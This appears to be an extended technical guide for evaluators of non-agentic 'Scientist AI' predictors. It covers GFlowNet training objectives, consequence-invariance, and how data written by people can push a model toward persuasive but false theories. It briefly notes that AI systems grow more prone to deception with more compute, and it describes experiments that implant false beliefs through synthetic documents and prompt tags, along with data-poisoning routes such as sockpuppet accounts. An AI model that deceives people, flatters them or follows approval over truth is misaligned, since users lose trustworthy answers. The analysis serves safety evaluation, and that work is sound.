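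An evaluator should also ask whether the developers raised R to a power. Whitammer and colleagues did so in their experiments on molecules and short proteins, using powers between 3 and 16, which makes a sampler favor the highest scores more strongly. With a power of 3, the lake scores become 216, 27 and 1, and the sampler produces the poisoning theory only 0.4 percent of the time. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being true, so the sampler would be badly overconfident, even though the low rate may look like extra protection against persuasion. With a power of one half, the sampler would produce the theory too often, 19 percent of the time.

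### Why a single optimum matters

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues stress that their training objective has a single optimal solution. The 2026 paper makes this a requirement. The training objective J(Q) must equal 0 when the Predictor Q matches P_n, the posterior after n observations, and must be greater than 0 for every other Q.

This is the designers' strongest argument. If people like two answers equally, a network trained only to maximize approval can split probability between them in any way without losing reward. Something other than the reward then determines the split, perhaps a habit learned from human text or, in a more capable system, a goal of its own. Training to match a posterior has a single optimum, so if the posterior is 60, 30 and 10 percent, any other distribution has a higher loss, and the network can't choose the more pleasing of several equally good answers.

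Bengio and colleagues add that the posterior has no separate policy for reporting beliefs. Its answer to a question about a statement is just the probability it assigns to that statement, so at the optimum flattery cannot make the report differ from the belief.

The 2025 plan cites evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. If the posterior is the objective's only optimum, extra computing power should instead reduce any excess probability that a network gives to the poisoning theory.

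A unique optimum by itself rules out very little, though. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a proof that RLHF with a KL penalty also has a unique optimum, and so does a GFlowNet with approval as its score. In the lake example, these optima give the poisoning theory 65 and 56 percent respectively, and the network is no freer to deviate from them than from 10 percent. The designers' argument therefore needs both a unique optimum and a target that does not depend on approval. An evaluator who hears only that "the objective has a unique solution" should ask what the solution is.

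The optimum is also unique only if training can reach every theory. A sampler that never proposes hot weather, the kind of omission that worried Bengio in 2024, could set Z to 4 and give algae 75 percent and poisoning 25 percent. Its loss would be zero on everything it produces, because 4 × 0.75 / 3 and 4 × 0.25 / 1 both equal 1. Training only on the sampler's own proposals would therefore never correct the omission. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) states that, to prevent this, the training paths must come from a distribution that gives every possible path some chance. Zero average loss then implies zero loss everywhere.

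Their analysis also shows why an evaluator should read the update rule as well as the loss. A network can lower its average loss by correcting its errors, or by moving its samples away from the theories where it makes them. The full gradient of the average loss contains both effects. Standard GFlowNet training treats the sampling distribution as fixed during each update, so it keeps only the correction. A developer who let the gradient flow through the sampling step would also reward the network for avoiding theories where it makes errors, even with the right loss formula and the right R.

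Dall'Antonia and colleagues propose reversing the avoidance effect only for paths that get too little probability, so that training sends the sampler toward those errors. Reversing it for all errors would make some of them worse. The poisoning theory, for example, has a large error because it appears too often, at 20 percent, and sending the sampler toward it would make it appear even more often.

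A unique distribution over finished theories doesn't by itself determine the order in which the network adds their parts. Whitammer and colleagues point out that if training also adjusts the backward probabilities, many solutions produce the right totals but add the parts in different orders. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) likewise states that the minimum is unique when the backward probabilities are fixed. If users see the statements in the order in which the network added them, the network could give the poisoning theory a probability of exactly 10 percent and still tell it in the most gripping order. A Predictor that returns only a number doesn't have this freedom.

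Training also pushes the network less strongly toward the optimum as it gets close. At 20 percent, the loss on the poisoning theory was 0.48. At 11 percent, it is (ln 1.1)², or about 0.009, roughly one fiftieth as much. A trained network may well keep errors this small.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

Consequence-invariance applies to the update rule and the choice of which checkpoint (saved version of the network) to keep, as well as to the loss, because a good loss doesn't stop developers from rewarding the network in other ways. It bans rewarding the network for its effects, whether those effects occurred or somebody only predicted or wanted them. The ban on rewarding predicted effects matters for approval training, because a reward model predicts how people will react before any user has seen the answer.

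Choosing among checkpoints can reward approval even when the training loss doesn't. Suppose a developer has saved 20 versions of the lake sampler that have nearly equal losses and give the poisoning theory between 8 and 12 percent. The developer releases several and keeps the one whose users come back most often. If users enjoy the poisoning theory, that is probably a version near 12 percent. The damage is limited because the developer can only choose among versions that training produced, but it grows if the versions differ more. The 2026 design lets the developer compare checkpoints only by measures calculated from the fixed training data. This rules out even choosing the version whose forecasts turned out most accurate after release, because a system can make a forecast come true by influencing events.

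The requirement allows the Predictor to learn about consequences. It can estimate how many readers would believe the poisoning theory, or what they would do next, and training can penalize it for departing from the posterior on those questions. But readers' belief in the theory must not raise or lower its reward. If the developers later observe what readers did, they can add this to the data for a new training run, as another event to explain.

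Bengio and colleagues describe one way to build this separation into the code. One part of the objective trains the network to explain the fixed data, and another trains it to predict the future from those explanations. A stop-gradient between the two parts keeps updates from flowing backward from the predictions to the explanations. An error in predicting how the town will react to the news then can't change the network's explanation of what killed the fish.

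Some predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose that publishing a 20 percent chance that residents will stop swimming in the lake makes the chance 20 percent, and publishing 80 percent makes it 80 percent. Either number would be accurate once published. The training target is still unique, because the Predictor learns what would follow from publishing each number. But the surrounding software, which the designers call the scaffold, has to choose which number to publish, and they require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. An evaluator should read those criteria, because a rule that picked whichever forecast users preferred would bring back the influence of approval, which training had excluded.

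The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, using relabelings of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability. One example is swapping heads and tails for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if no such relabeling changes its answers, and an objective is consequence-invariant if no such relabeling changes the scores it gives. The posterior is always consequence-invariant. An objective that rewarded a Predictor for making the coin land heads would not be, because swapping the labels would change the score.

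In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast shifts the odds of each step. If the world is symmetric about zero, an invariant Predictor can't push the marker toward +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 must have a mirror image toward −5. It can still push the marker toward zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that invariance is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

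The gap is much wider for persuasive theories. Whether somebody poisoned the lake is a question about the past, and no allowed relabeling changes the past, so a Predictor passes the mathematical test whether it answers 10 percent or 90 percent. Even an objective that rewarded it for matching a fixed table of approval scores would pass, as long as the table covered only theories about past events. The design rules out such an objective in two other ways, by requiring that the posterior be the only optimum and by banning, in plain language, rewards for predicted reactions. For a system that explains data, an evaluator should check these two requirements and give little weight to a proof of mathematical invariance.

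None of these rules constrains R itself. Bengio and colleagues list a neutral prior and neutral data as a separate condition, and their analysis does not cover a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to steer outcomes. Suppose users complain that the lake system is dull, and its developers double the prior for deliberate wrongdoing in the next release. The scores become 6, 3 and 2, and the poisoning theory rises from 10 to 18 percent, although the loss formula, update rule and checkpoint rule have not changed. An evaluator therefore needs both R's current formula and its history, including who changed it and why.

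## Check what the system learns from human-written claims

Most of the evidence developers can give an AI system is text that people wrote, and people tend to repeat what convinces them. The data may therefore favor persuasive theories before training starts. If the system mistakes gossip for good evidence, its posterior will give the poisoning theory too high a probability, even if the reward doesn't depend on human approval.

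### Records of who said what

Scientist AI's defense against this is contextualization, which sorts training data into factual observations and communication acts. Bengio and colleagues count only directly measured values, proven statements and the outputs of programs that somebody ran as factual observations. By default, everything else is a communication act, recorded with its speaker, source, venue and date. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Bengio counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

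The designers' standard example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data records only that the society stated this, which is true. But users want to know about the Earth, and a system that only learned what flat-earthers write couldn't tell them. The design therefore requires the Explainer to include "x is true" among the candidate explanations whenever a record shows someone claiming x. The Predictor then has to give that statement a probability, even in fields such as history and psychology, where factual observations are scarce.

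Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model needn't treat a flat Earth as true even if many people assert it. A shared false belief would also explain their assertions, and that explanation fits everything else known about the planet.

The flat Earth is an easy case, though, because satellites and time zones provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For the lake, there may be little evidence besides what people say. The rule is also one-sided, because it guarantees that the Explainer considers the truth of x, but not that it considers "people repeat x because it makes a good story". If the Explainer never proposes the second explanation, the truth of x may be the best one left, so developers could require it to propose both.

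### Ten posts about the lake

Suppose the poisoning theory has a 10 percent probability before anyone reads the residents' posts. Ten residents posted about the dead fish, and all ten blamed the dismissed worker. A resident who posts about the fish blames him 40 percent of the time if he did it and 20 percent of the time if he didn't, so a post blaming him is twice as likely if the theory is true.

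The ten posts multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by their likelihood ratio (their probability if the theory is true divided by their probability if it is false), which depends on how they came about:

| How the posts came about | Likelihood ratio for all ten | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ten residents reached their conclusions independently | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 99% |
| Nine residents copied the first | 2 | 18% |
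| The story spreads equally well whether true or false | 1 | 10% |
| The story spreads twice as well if false | 1/2 | 5% |

The rows use the same posts and differ only in the system's model of why people speak. The system can reach 99 percent just by counting one person's guess ten times.

Treating posts as events to explain gives a system that allows for copying a good chance of detecting it here. If the residents wrote independently, all ten would blame the worker only about once in 10,000 times, even if he was guilty. If nine copied the first, all ten would blame him 40 percent of the time. Even if the system initially gives copying only a 1 in 1,000 chance and otherwise assumes independence, its probability for the poisoning theory after ten matching posts is about 22 percent, not 99.

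However, the ten matching posts don't help it choose between 18 percent and 10 percent, because they would match whether people were copying a somewhat informed resident or passing on a good story. A thousand more copies wouldn't help either.

### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Statisticians have long known how to estimate how reliable sources are without knowing the right answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) did this with anesthetists' assessments of patients. The method starts with a guess at each right answer, such as the majority opinion, and uses the guesses to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

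An example shows why this can work. Suppose three newspapers answer a long list of yes-or-no questions and are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the questions. The first and third agree on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent.

For each pair, let c be the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The three values are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For a newspaper with accuracy a, let b = 2a − 1. If errors are independent, c for any pair is the product of the two newspapers' b values, which gives

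b₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So b₁ is 0.8, and the first newspaper's accuracy is 90 percent. Nobody had to check a single answer. (The equation also allows b₁ = −0.8, an accuracy of 10 percent. People usually rule this out by assuming that most sources are right more often than not.)

Now suppose the newspapers ignore the truth and print the more exciting answer 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time. Each pair still agrees as often as before, on 74, 58 and 56 percent of the questions, so the same calculation still gives 90, 80 and 60 percent. But these numbers now measure how often each newspaper prints the more exciting answer. We can infer from the agreement that the newspapers respond to something in common, but we can't tell from their answers whether it is the truth.

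Some patterns of testimony do help. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) extended this kind of model to sources that copy. Two sources that share an unusual mistake have probably copied, because independent sources are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same unusual mistake. Agreement between speakers with opposed interests also helps. If the worker's family and his former employer both say he did it, they are less likely to agree just because they both like the story.

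Verified facts, or anchors, can directly show whether a source reports what is true or what is appealing. Suppose laboratory measurements settle 20 of the newspapers' questions, and excitement is unrelated to truth. A newspaper that prints the exciting answer should get about 10 right. A score of 18 is about 1,600 times more probable from a source that is right 90 percent of the time than from one that is right half the time. Anchors also rule out the solution in which the system treats every reliable source as unreliable.

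The system learns from anchors how speakers behave on the questions those anchors cover, and it has to assume that they behave similarly elsewhere. A newspaper might be right 95 percent of the time about rainfall but 60 percent of the time about crime. If it reports that the worker poisoned the lake, applying the rainfall figure raises the theory's probability from 10 to 68 percent, while the crime figure raises it only to 14 percent. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that Learn2Discern, a benchmark of how language models use news outlets' reliability, described this variation between claims as a core limitation of giving each source one overall rating. The problem is worse for persuasive theories because they do best on questions that are hard to check, where anchors are rare.

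### Learning whom to trust during training

Neural networks can learn from anchors how reliable a source is, without a special algorithm. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They replaced famous people's names with invented aliases, then trained the model on statements saying who each alias was and on questions and answers about the aliases. A random string of characters preceded each statement, with one string used only for statements that matched the answers and another only for statements that didn't.

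In a later round of training, the model saw statements about new aliases, with no answers to check them against. It learned more from the statements with the reliable string. The difference was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented news outlets that contradicted each other about chatbots. The trained model repeated the claims of whichever outlet had more often matched the demonstrations in its data.

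Both experiments are old and used artificial data, but they support a central part of the design. A network can learn to treat sources differently if training attaches sources to claims and includes some known answers.

Two further results from Krasheninnikov and colleagues are less reassuring. In one test, the model absorbed statements marked with a new string better than those marked with the reliable string, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In another, they made the strings slightly less consistent, so the mostly reliable one sometimes preceded a false statement. The model then followed the false statement more than the answers it had seen about the same alias. A good record on checked claims can therefore make the model more likely to accept a source's occasional errors, much as it does with people.

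### Bias in the scientific record

Like residents' posts, scientific papers are a selected sample, because journals choose which results to print. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 10 percent, and an experiment gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false. One published positive result raises the probability to 64 percent. But if ten laboratories ran the experiment and journals printed only positive results, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one positive result even if the hypothesis is false. The same paper then raises the probability to only about 22 percent, and a reader can't tell from one paper how many laboratories ran the experiment.

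Citations can add to the problem. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined studies that large projects had tried to replicate from psychology, economics and general science journals. Findings that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, even after the projects published the failures. Only 12 percent of the later citations of failed findings acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results.

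A system that counted each citation as another report in favor would thus have given extra weight to the wrong studies in this sample. Missing corrections matter too. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that text gives a language model epistemic support only if the correction of errors survives both the selection of texts and the training. It predicts that training preserves general patterns of discourse more consistently than it preserves who said something or what later undermined it. Contextualization would keep the source and date of a claim, but it can't supply a correction that nobody wrote.

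The formal posterior can account for such selection in principle. Bengio and colleagues include variables that indicate which statement became each observation, so the posterior reflects the fact that this record entered the dataset rather than another. If the system's theories include one in which journals prefer surprising results, the posterior can discount surprising papers.

Bengio and colleagues expect replicated measurements to be among the data that train the factual mode directly, and the system could also learn from failed replications which kinds of paper to doubt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite evidence that experts predict replication well, which suggests that many weak papers have visible signs of weakness. But projects have repeated only a small fraction of published studies, so the system would have to apply what it learned to fields where nobody has checked.

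### Why the designers expect facts to win out

Bengio and colleagues rely on the assumption that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give a central role to facts about the world, and not just to other things people said. They call this factual latent dominance. A latent variable is something the data never show directly, such as whether the worker poisoned the lake.

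Bengio and colleagues give three arguments for this assumption. Events usually cause beliefs, and beliefs cause statements, so a model that includes the events should predict the statements better. One fact can also explain many statements, as when a compound's property explains reports of it from different laboratories, years and languages. Finally, facts constrain one another, whereas two people can make statements that contradict each other. They present the assumption as a premise to test and don't claim to have proved it.

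A widespread human taste for certain stories is also a fact about the world that can explain many statements at once. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a rumor that somebody poisoned the water, and each rumor has a prior probability of 10 percent. The prior probability that all of them are true is 0.1 to the power 1,000, equivalent to about 3,300 bits of description length. A theory that people spread poisoning stories whether or not they are true might take 100 bits. A prior that favors short descriptions would give this theory a much higher probability, and each rumor would stay at 10 percent. In this case, the preference for simple explanations protects the system from persuasive theories.

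It can also do the opposite. Suppose a rumor appeals to people for reasons specific to it, which take 20 bits to describe and explain nothing else. Accepting the rumor as true takes only about 3.3 bits. If these are the only two explanations, the system will be almost certain that the rumor is true. The designers' argument therefore holds better for familiar kinds of persuasive story than for new ones.

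A model can give human psychology a central role and dismiss the rumor, or it can give that role to a poisoning that never happened. Factual latent dominance would hold in either case, because the assumption doesn't specify which facts explain a claim.

### What "true" comes to mean

Even if the system uses "x is true" as an explanation, the phrase has to mean what users take it to mean. It might come to mean something closer to "people who seem informed accept x". For most claims in the data, the two statements would get similar probabilities.

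Bengio and colleagues argue that what they call semantic anchoring works against such drift. The same words describe both a possible fact and what people claim about it, so the simplest representation gives them one meaning in both uses. A hidden second meaning would need extra description, and it would have to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences. Bengio named drifting meanings when asked in the FAR.AI talk which part of the plan might be hard. He said he couldn't completely rule out drift, and proposed testing whether the meanings match those in a normal language model.

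That test could miss the drift that matters here, because a normal language model also learned its meanings from what people write. Some tests in the 2026 paper have a similar weakness. The paper suggests checking that answers stay the same when a claim is paraphrased or translated, and that they are consistent across claims that contradict or imply each other. People who accept a claim usually accept its paraphrase and reject its opposite, so a system that had learned "accepted" in place of "true" could pass most of these checks.

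A better test would use claims for which what people accepted differs from what was true, such as a popular finding that later measurements refuted. The system would get the earlier measurements and the enthusiastic commentary, but not the refutation. If the commentary alone raises the probability of "x is true" by more than the commentators' reliability warrants, the meaning of that statement has shifted or the system's model of testimony is wrong.

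Work on existing models gives limited reassurance. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined the internal activations of 16 open models as they processed statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, including some about invented things, such as a city called Staakess. The models encoded true, false and neither as three distinct signals, and the signal for false was not simply the opposite of the signal for true. Common methods that look for a single scale from false to true proved unreliable. Ordinary training on text evidently produces internal signals related to truth. But informed people accept the true statements about cities and drugs, so the result doesn't show whether the signals track truth or acceptance.

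### Claims that someone planted

Bengio and colleagues' analysis excludes data engineered to steer outcomes. They think such data would be hard to arrange and very unlikely to arise by accident.

That may be right about an engineered catastrophe. But human-written claims can tilt toward persuasive theories without anyone planning it, because millions of people each repeat what they find convincing. Deliberate campaigns are also common, and much simpler than the attack the paper excludes. One person with ten accounts could write all ten posts about the lake, or ten people could post a theory an AI system wrote. If the records list ten names and the system treats them as ten independent witnesses, it arrives at a probability of 99 percent.

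When an audience member asked about poisoned data, Bengio said developers must verify that a web page came from the site listed as its source. He added that separate syntax for data and instructions would keep the system from treating text on a web page as instructions. Both measures are sensible, but neither would reveal that ten accounts belong to one person.

### How current models treat sources

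Current language models can't stand in for the model of testimony that Scientist AI needs. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave older models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models' answers depended heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, and little on features that people value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

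More recent models still have trouble using a source's stated reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test of two models, Gemma and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions. The prompt stated how often a predictor was right and then gave its answer. With four options, a predictor that is right 25 percent of the time provides no information. If it is right 1 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly, the odds that its answer is correct should fall by a factor of about 33. Both models moved toward the predictor's answer at 25 percent and even at 0 percent, and they moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent.

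Labels that suggest authority have an effect of their own. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models' answers shifted more toward opinions presented as coming from human experts than toward those of other language models. The experiment randomized whether the opinion was correct, so the label carried no information. (The models had no way of knowing this, and deferring to experts is usually reasonable. The result shows sensitivity to the label, not a mistake in itself.)

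*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, offers an explanation for such weaknesses. Developers train language models on documents without source information, so the models have to tell sources apart mostly by style. Contextualization would supply this information from the start. Researchers have trained models on documents with web addresses attached, but so far only in small demonstrations.

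### Training on text marked as false

A label can keep a claim from becoming a belief only if it works during training as well as in a prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Believe It or Not*. They used a language model to write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them, and checked whether it used the claim in later answers. The claims they tested included absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.

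The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version also identified which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd claims, which the models already had strong reasons to reject, but had little or no effect on the plausible ones, where a persuasive falsehood would do the most damage. When asked directly, the models could recognize that the documents were untrustworthy.

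The apparent credibility of the sources also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the model learned the claims about equally well in each case. Consistency and direct repetition mattered much more. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

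One intervention did stop the learning. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a prompt said that the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer acted on the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents worked only partly.

These results are evidence against a simpler version of contextualization that adds labels to the text but keeps next-word training. They don't refute the full proposal, because Scientist AI would change the objective as well as the labels. In these experiments, training still rewarded the model for predicting the words of each document. The loss didn't require it to keep "a document says x" apart from "x is true", and the training data included no measurements that contradicted the claims. Researchers could test any prototype by showing it a plausible false claim in thousands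 of records from sources with no track record of accuracy, then checking whether its probability for "x is true" rises.

### Claims that enter as facts

Misclassifying a claim is more serious than misjudging a speaker, because the posterior treats every factual observation as certain. If someone's accusation against the worker enters the dataset as a fact, the probability of the poisoning theory rises to 100 percent, and no later evidence can lower it.

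Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a network can learn to treat text as true because of its label. They trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen model on documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document began with its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the same tag in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model acted on these facts without attributing them to the prompt 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after 10,000.

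The trained model also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. A tool for reading its internal activations found little sign of words such as "false" or "mistaken". However, the model abandoned its claims more easily when challenged than models trained separately on each false fact.

Contextualization only works if networks can learn what a label means and apply it to new statements, so the experiment is encouraging in that respect. It also suggests that a network may not detect when someone has put the label on the wrong statement.

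The published descriptions don't fully specify what counts as a verified fact. The definition covers measurements, program outputs and proofs, but the 2026 paper's example is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero's is that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many observations rather than measuring them directly, so somebody has to decide which inferences are secure enough to count.

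In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host suggested that an early version could use a list of trusted facts produced by language models with some human oversight, limited at first to things that 99.9 percent of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. Most statements that pass such a filter are surely true, and the filter would keep out the accusation against the worker. But because it selects by agreement, any errors that get through will be ones that nearly everyone finds convincing. The system would then use those errors to judge other sources, and would rate people who repeat them as more reliable than people who object.

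Bengio and colleagues accept that sorting will sometimes go wrong, and recommend data-quality checks and more frequent abstention. To catch persuasive errors, the checks should examine why each statement was classified as a fact. Reviewers could look for a measurement, program or proof behind each record in a random sample of the factual records, and estimate how many rest on agreement alone.

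## Check whether the prior and likelihood were learned from human writing

Even if every record is sorted correctly, the system still needs a prior and a likelihood, and a developer can most easily get both from a language model. If that model favors persuasive theories, the resulting posterior will too, and so will a sampler that matches it perfectly.

A language model gives the probability that someone would write a statement, which can be far from the probability that the statement is true. Suppose a region has had 100 mass deaths of fish, of which heat caused 60, algae 30 and poisoning 10. Newspapers ran one article about each heat case, two about each algae case and thirty about each poisoning, so 300 of the 420 articles are about poisoning. A model that has learned from these articles will blame poisoning about 71 percent of the time, although poisoning caused only 10 percent of the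 cases. Source labels wouldn't correct this, because every article is accurate and the distortion comes entirely from what people find worth writing about.

Text probabilities also break rules that probabilities of truth must obey. A theory can't be more probable than one of its parts, but if 80 of 100 articles blaming a worker also mention his motive, the version with the motive is four times as probable in text as the version without it. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100 percent, but hardly anyone writes that a lake was not poisoned unless somebody has suggested that it was. Both rules can be used to quickly test any number that a developer calls a prior.

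In the 2026 design, the probability that someone would write a claim is separate from the probability that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could still make ordinary next-word predictions if queried about statements of the form "the text continues with this word". It could then assign a high probability to an article about the lake blaming poison, while assigning a low probability to poison having killed the fish.

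### A posterior over text

The best worked case of a sampler whose prior and likelihood both come from a language model is by Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. Yoshua Bengio is a co-author. They wanted a network that, given a question X and its answer Y, would produce chains of reasoning Z that lead from one to the other. As the score of a chain, they used the probability that a language model gives to the whole text, which splits into three factors:

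p(XZY) = p(X) × p(Z | X) × p(Y | XZ)

The first factor is the same for every chain, so it doesn't affect the proportions. The second serves as the prior and is the probability that the text of the question continues with this chain. The third serves as the likelihood and is the probability that the answer comes next. A GFlowNet that matches this score samples from a Bayesian posterior, but over what would fill the gap between the question and the answer in the kind of text the language model learned from.

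Hu and colleagues also tested GFlowNet training with a target that did not come from the language model. They asked GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, for random integers between 0 and 100. It chose some numbers far more often than others, possibly because they are more common in human writing. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for any valid number removed most invalid answers but left these preferences in place. GFlowNet training toward equal probabilities almost eliminated them, lowering the KL divergence from the target from 3.37 to about 0.0001. It could remove this bias because the target did not contain it. When the language model supplies the target, the sampler learns to match the model's preferences too.

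Preferences learned from human writing are right for some tasks, such as writing fiction. In one experiment, the researchers took a model already trained on five-sentence stories and trained a sampler to write a missing fourth sentence, which often contains a turning point. The sampler's sentences were closer to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.184, compared with 0.081 for prompting and 0.094 for ordinary fine-tuning. But if the first three sentences described a quiet lake and the last one described dead fish, the same sampler would tend to write the turning point a storyteller would choose, whether or not it was the most probable cause of the deaths.

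Arithmetic was a different kind of test. The model had to solve additions and subtractions with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. It trained on 50 worked solutions and 1,000 further problems with answers, all with three or four numbers:

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward maximization (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
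| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

These gains are large and extend to problems longer than any in training. In a third task, sorting sentences from film reviews into facts and opinions, the GFlowNet scored 71.4 percent with ten labeled examples, compared with 64.3 percent for supervised fine-tuning, but it fell slightly behind with fifty.

The arithmetic result depends on the score including the correct answer. A chain that adds two numbers wrongly gets a low score because the correct answer is unlikely to follow it. In the lake example, the known outcome is that the fish died, and heat, algae and poison all lead to it, so including that outcome in the score doesn't expose a wrong explanation in the same way.

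A likelihood learned from text can be wrong as well. Say that a barrel of poison tipped into a lake this size kills most of the fish one time in five. People rarely write about the barrels that did nothing, so in text the fish die perhaps nine times in ten. The language model's probability of dead fish given poisoning would then be 4.5 times too high, in addition to any error in the prior.

Hu and colleagues write that their method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, so it does not reduce hallucination or improve calibration. A developer can therefore truthfully say that such a system samples from a Bayesian posterior, even though its theories may be as slanted as the text the model learned from.

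### When a checker supplies the evidence

Later work on larger models mostly keeps the language model as the prior and gets the evidence from a program that checks answers. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights this way on mathematics, and a 7-billion-weight model on programming. They scored each answer by multiplying the pretrained model's probability for its text by exp(βr), where r is the reward for correctness and β is 15. On mathematics benchmarks, their models did 10.0 percent better on average than models trained with GRPO, a popular method that maximizes the reward.

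A strong checker can outweigh the prior. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one multiplies the odds in favor of the right answer by e^15, or about 3.3 million. Even if the wrong answer were a thousand times more probable under the pretrained model, the right one would end up ahead by more than 3,000 to 1. (The actual training also rescales rewards within each group of eight answers, which widens the gap further.) But if the checker gives two answers the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the pretrained model. This happens with rival theories about the lake whenever the evidence can't separate them, which is also when a reader is most open to persuasion.

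*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scaled this approach up to a model with 235 billion weights. FlowRL had a small extra network that learned the normalizing constant Z, and its training was unstable, with extremely large updates in 55 of 421 steps. When Liu and colleagues replaced the learned constant with random noise, average accuracy was 36.19 percent, compared with 35.61 percent with the learned constant. They took this as a reason to drop the extra network and estimate the constant from each batch of answers. But Z ties the scores to probabilities, so if replacing it with noise makes no difference to accuracy, good benchmark results are weak evidence that a model has matched its target.

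There is a further catch in the formula. To keep long answers from destabilizing training, both methods divide the log-probabilities by the answer's length. At zero loss, an answer y with n tokens then satisfies

ln P(y) = ln P_ref(y) + n(βr − c)

where P_ref is the pretrained model's probability and c is the same for all answers to the question. The effect of the reward now grows with length. If βr − c is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens gains a factor of 2.7 and one of 500 tokens gains a factor of 148. Liu and colleagues call this a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when answers are about equally long, and they say that this holds for reasoning tasks. Theories can differ a lot in length, though, and a target with this term would favor the more elaborate of two theories that earned the same good score. An evaluator needs the formula that the developers actually trained on, because the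 one in the introduction of a paper may leave out such terms.

### Judges that learned from people

Most theories are never tested by a checker. An early experiment with formal proofs shows what developers tend to use instead. In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small GFlowNet to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A completed proof got the top score, and a step that Lean rejected got a very low one. A model trained on existing proofs scored attempts that were valid but unfinished, so those scores measured how much each step resembled what a mathematician would write next.

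Ho and colleagues described their method as "gated by the quality of our reward model". The best GFlowNet runs solved 9 of 20 test theorems, and supervised fine-tuning did about as well or better. Two years later, that result is mostly of historical interest, but the way the proofs were scored is still instructive. Style can affect the learned score given to an unfinished proof, but not Lean's verdict on a finished one. Scientific theories nearly always have to be scored the way unfinished proofs are.

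A developer who needs a likelihood for a theory in plain English may well use a language model to score how well the theory explains the data. That model has learned from human writing, and usually from human ratings too, like the reward models that Wen and colleagues used. Its mistakes can seriously harm the results. In the arithmetic task, reward maximization found chains of reasoning that scored highly but didn't use the calculator properly. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's inability to tell good reasoning from bad. The GFlowNet trained on the same kind of score did much better because it gives each mistakenly high-scoring chain only a share of the probability in proportion to its score, as with the false rating in the robot experiment.

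The size of that share depends on how the score uses the judge's rating. Suppose the target includes a factor of exp(βr), where r is the judge's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is 15. If the judge gives a theory an extra 0.1 for being well told, the theory's odds are multiplied by about 4.5. An extra 0.3 multiplies them by about 90. A preference that looks negligible in the ratings can therefore dominate the target.

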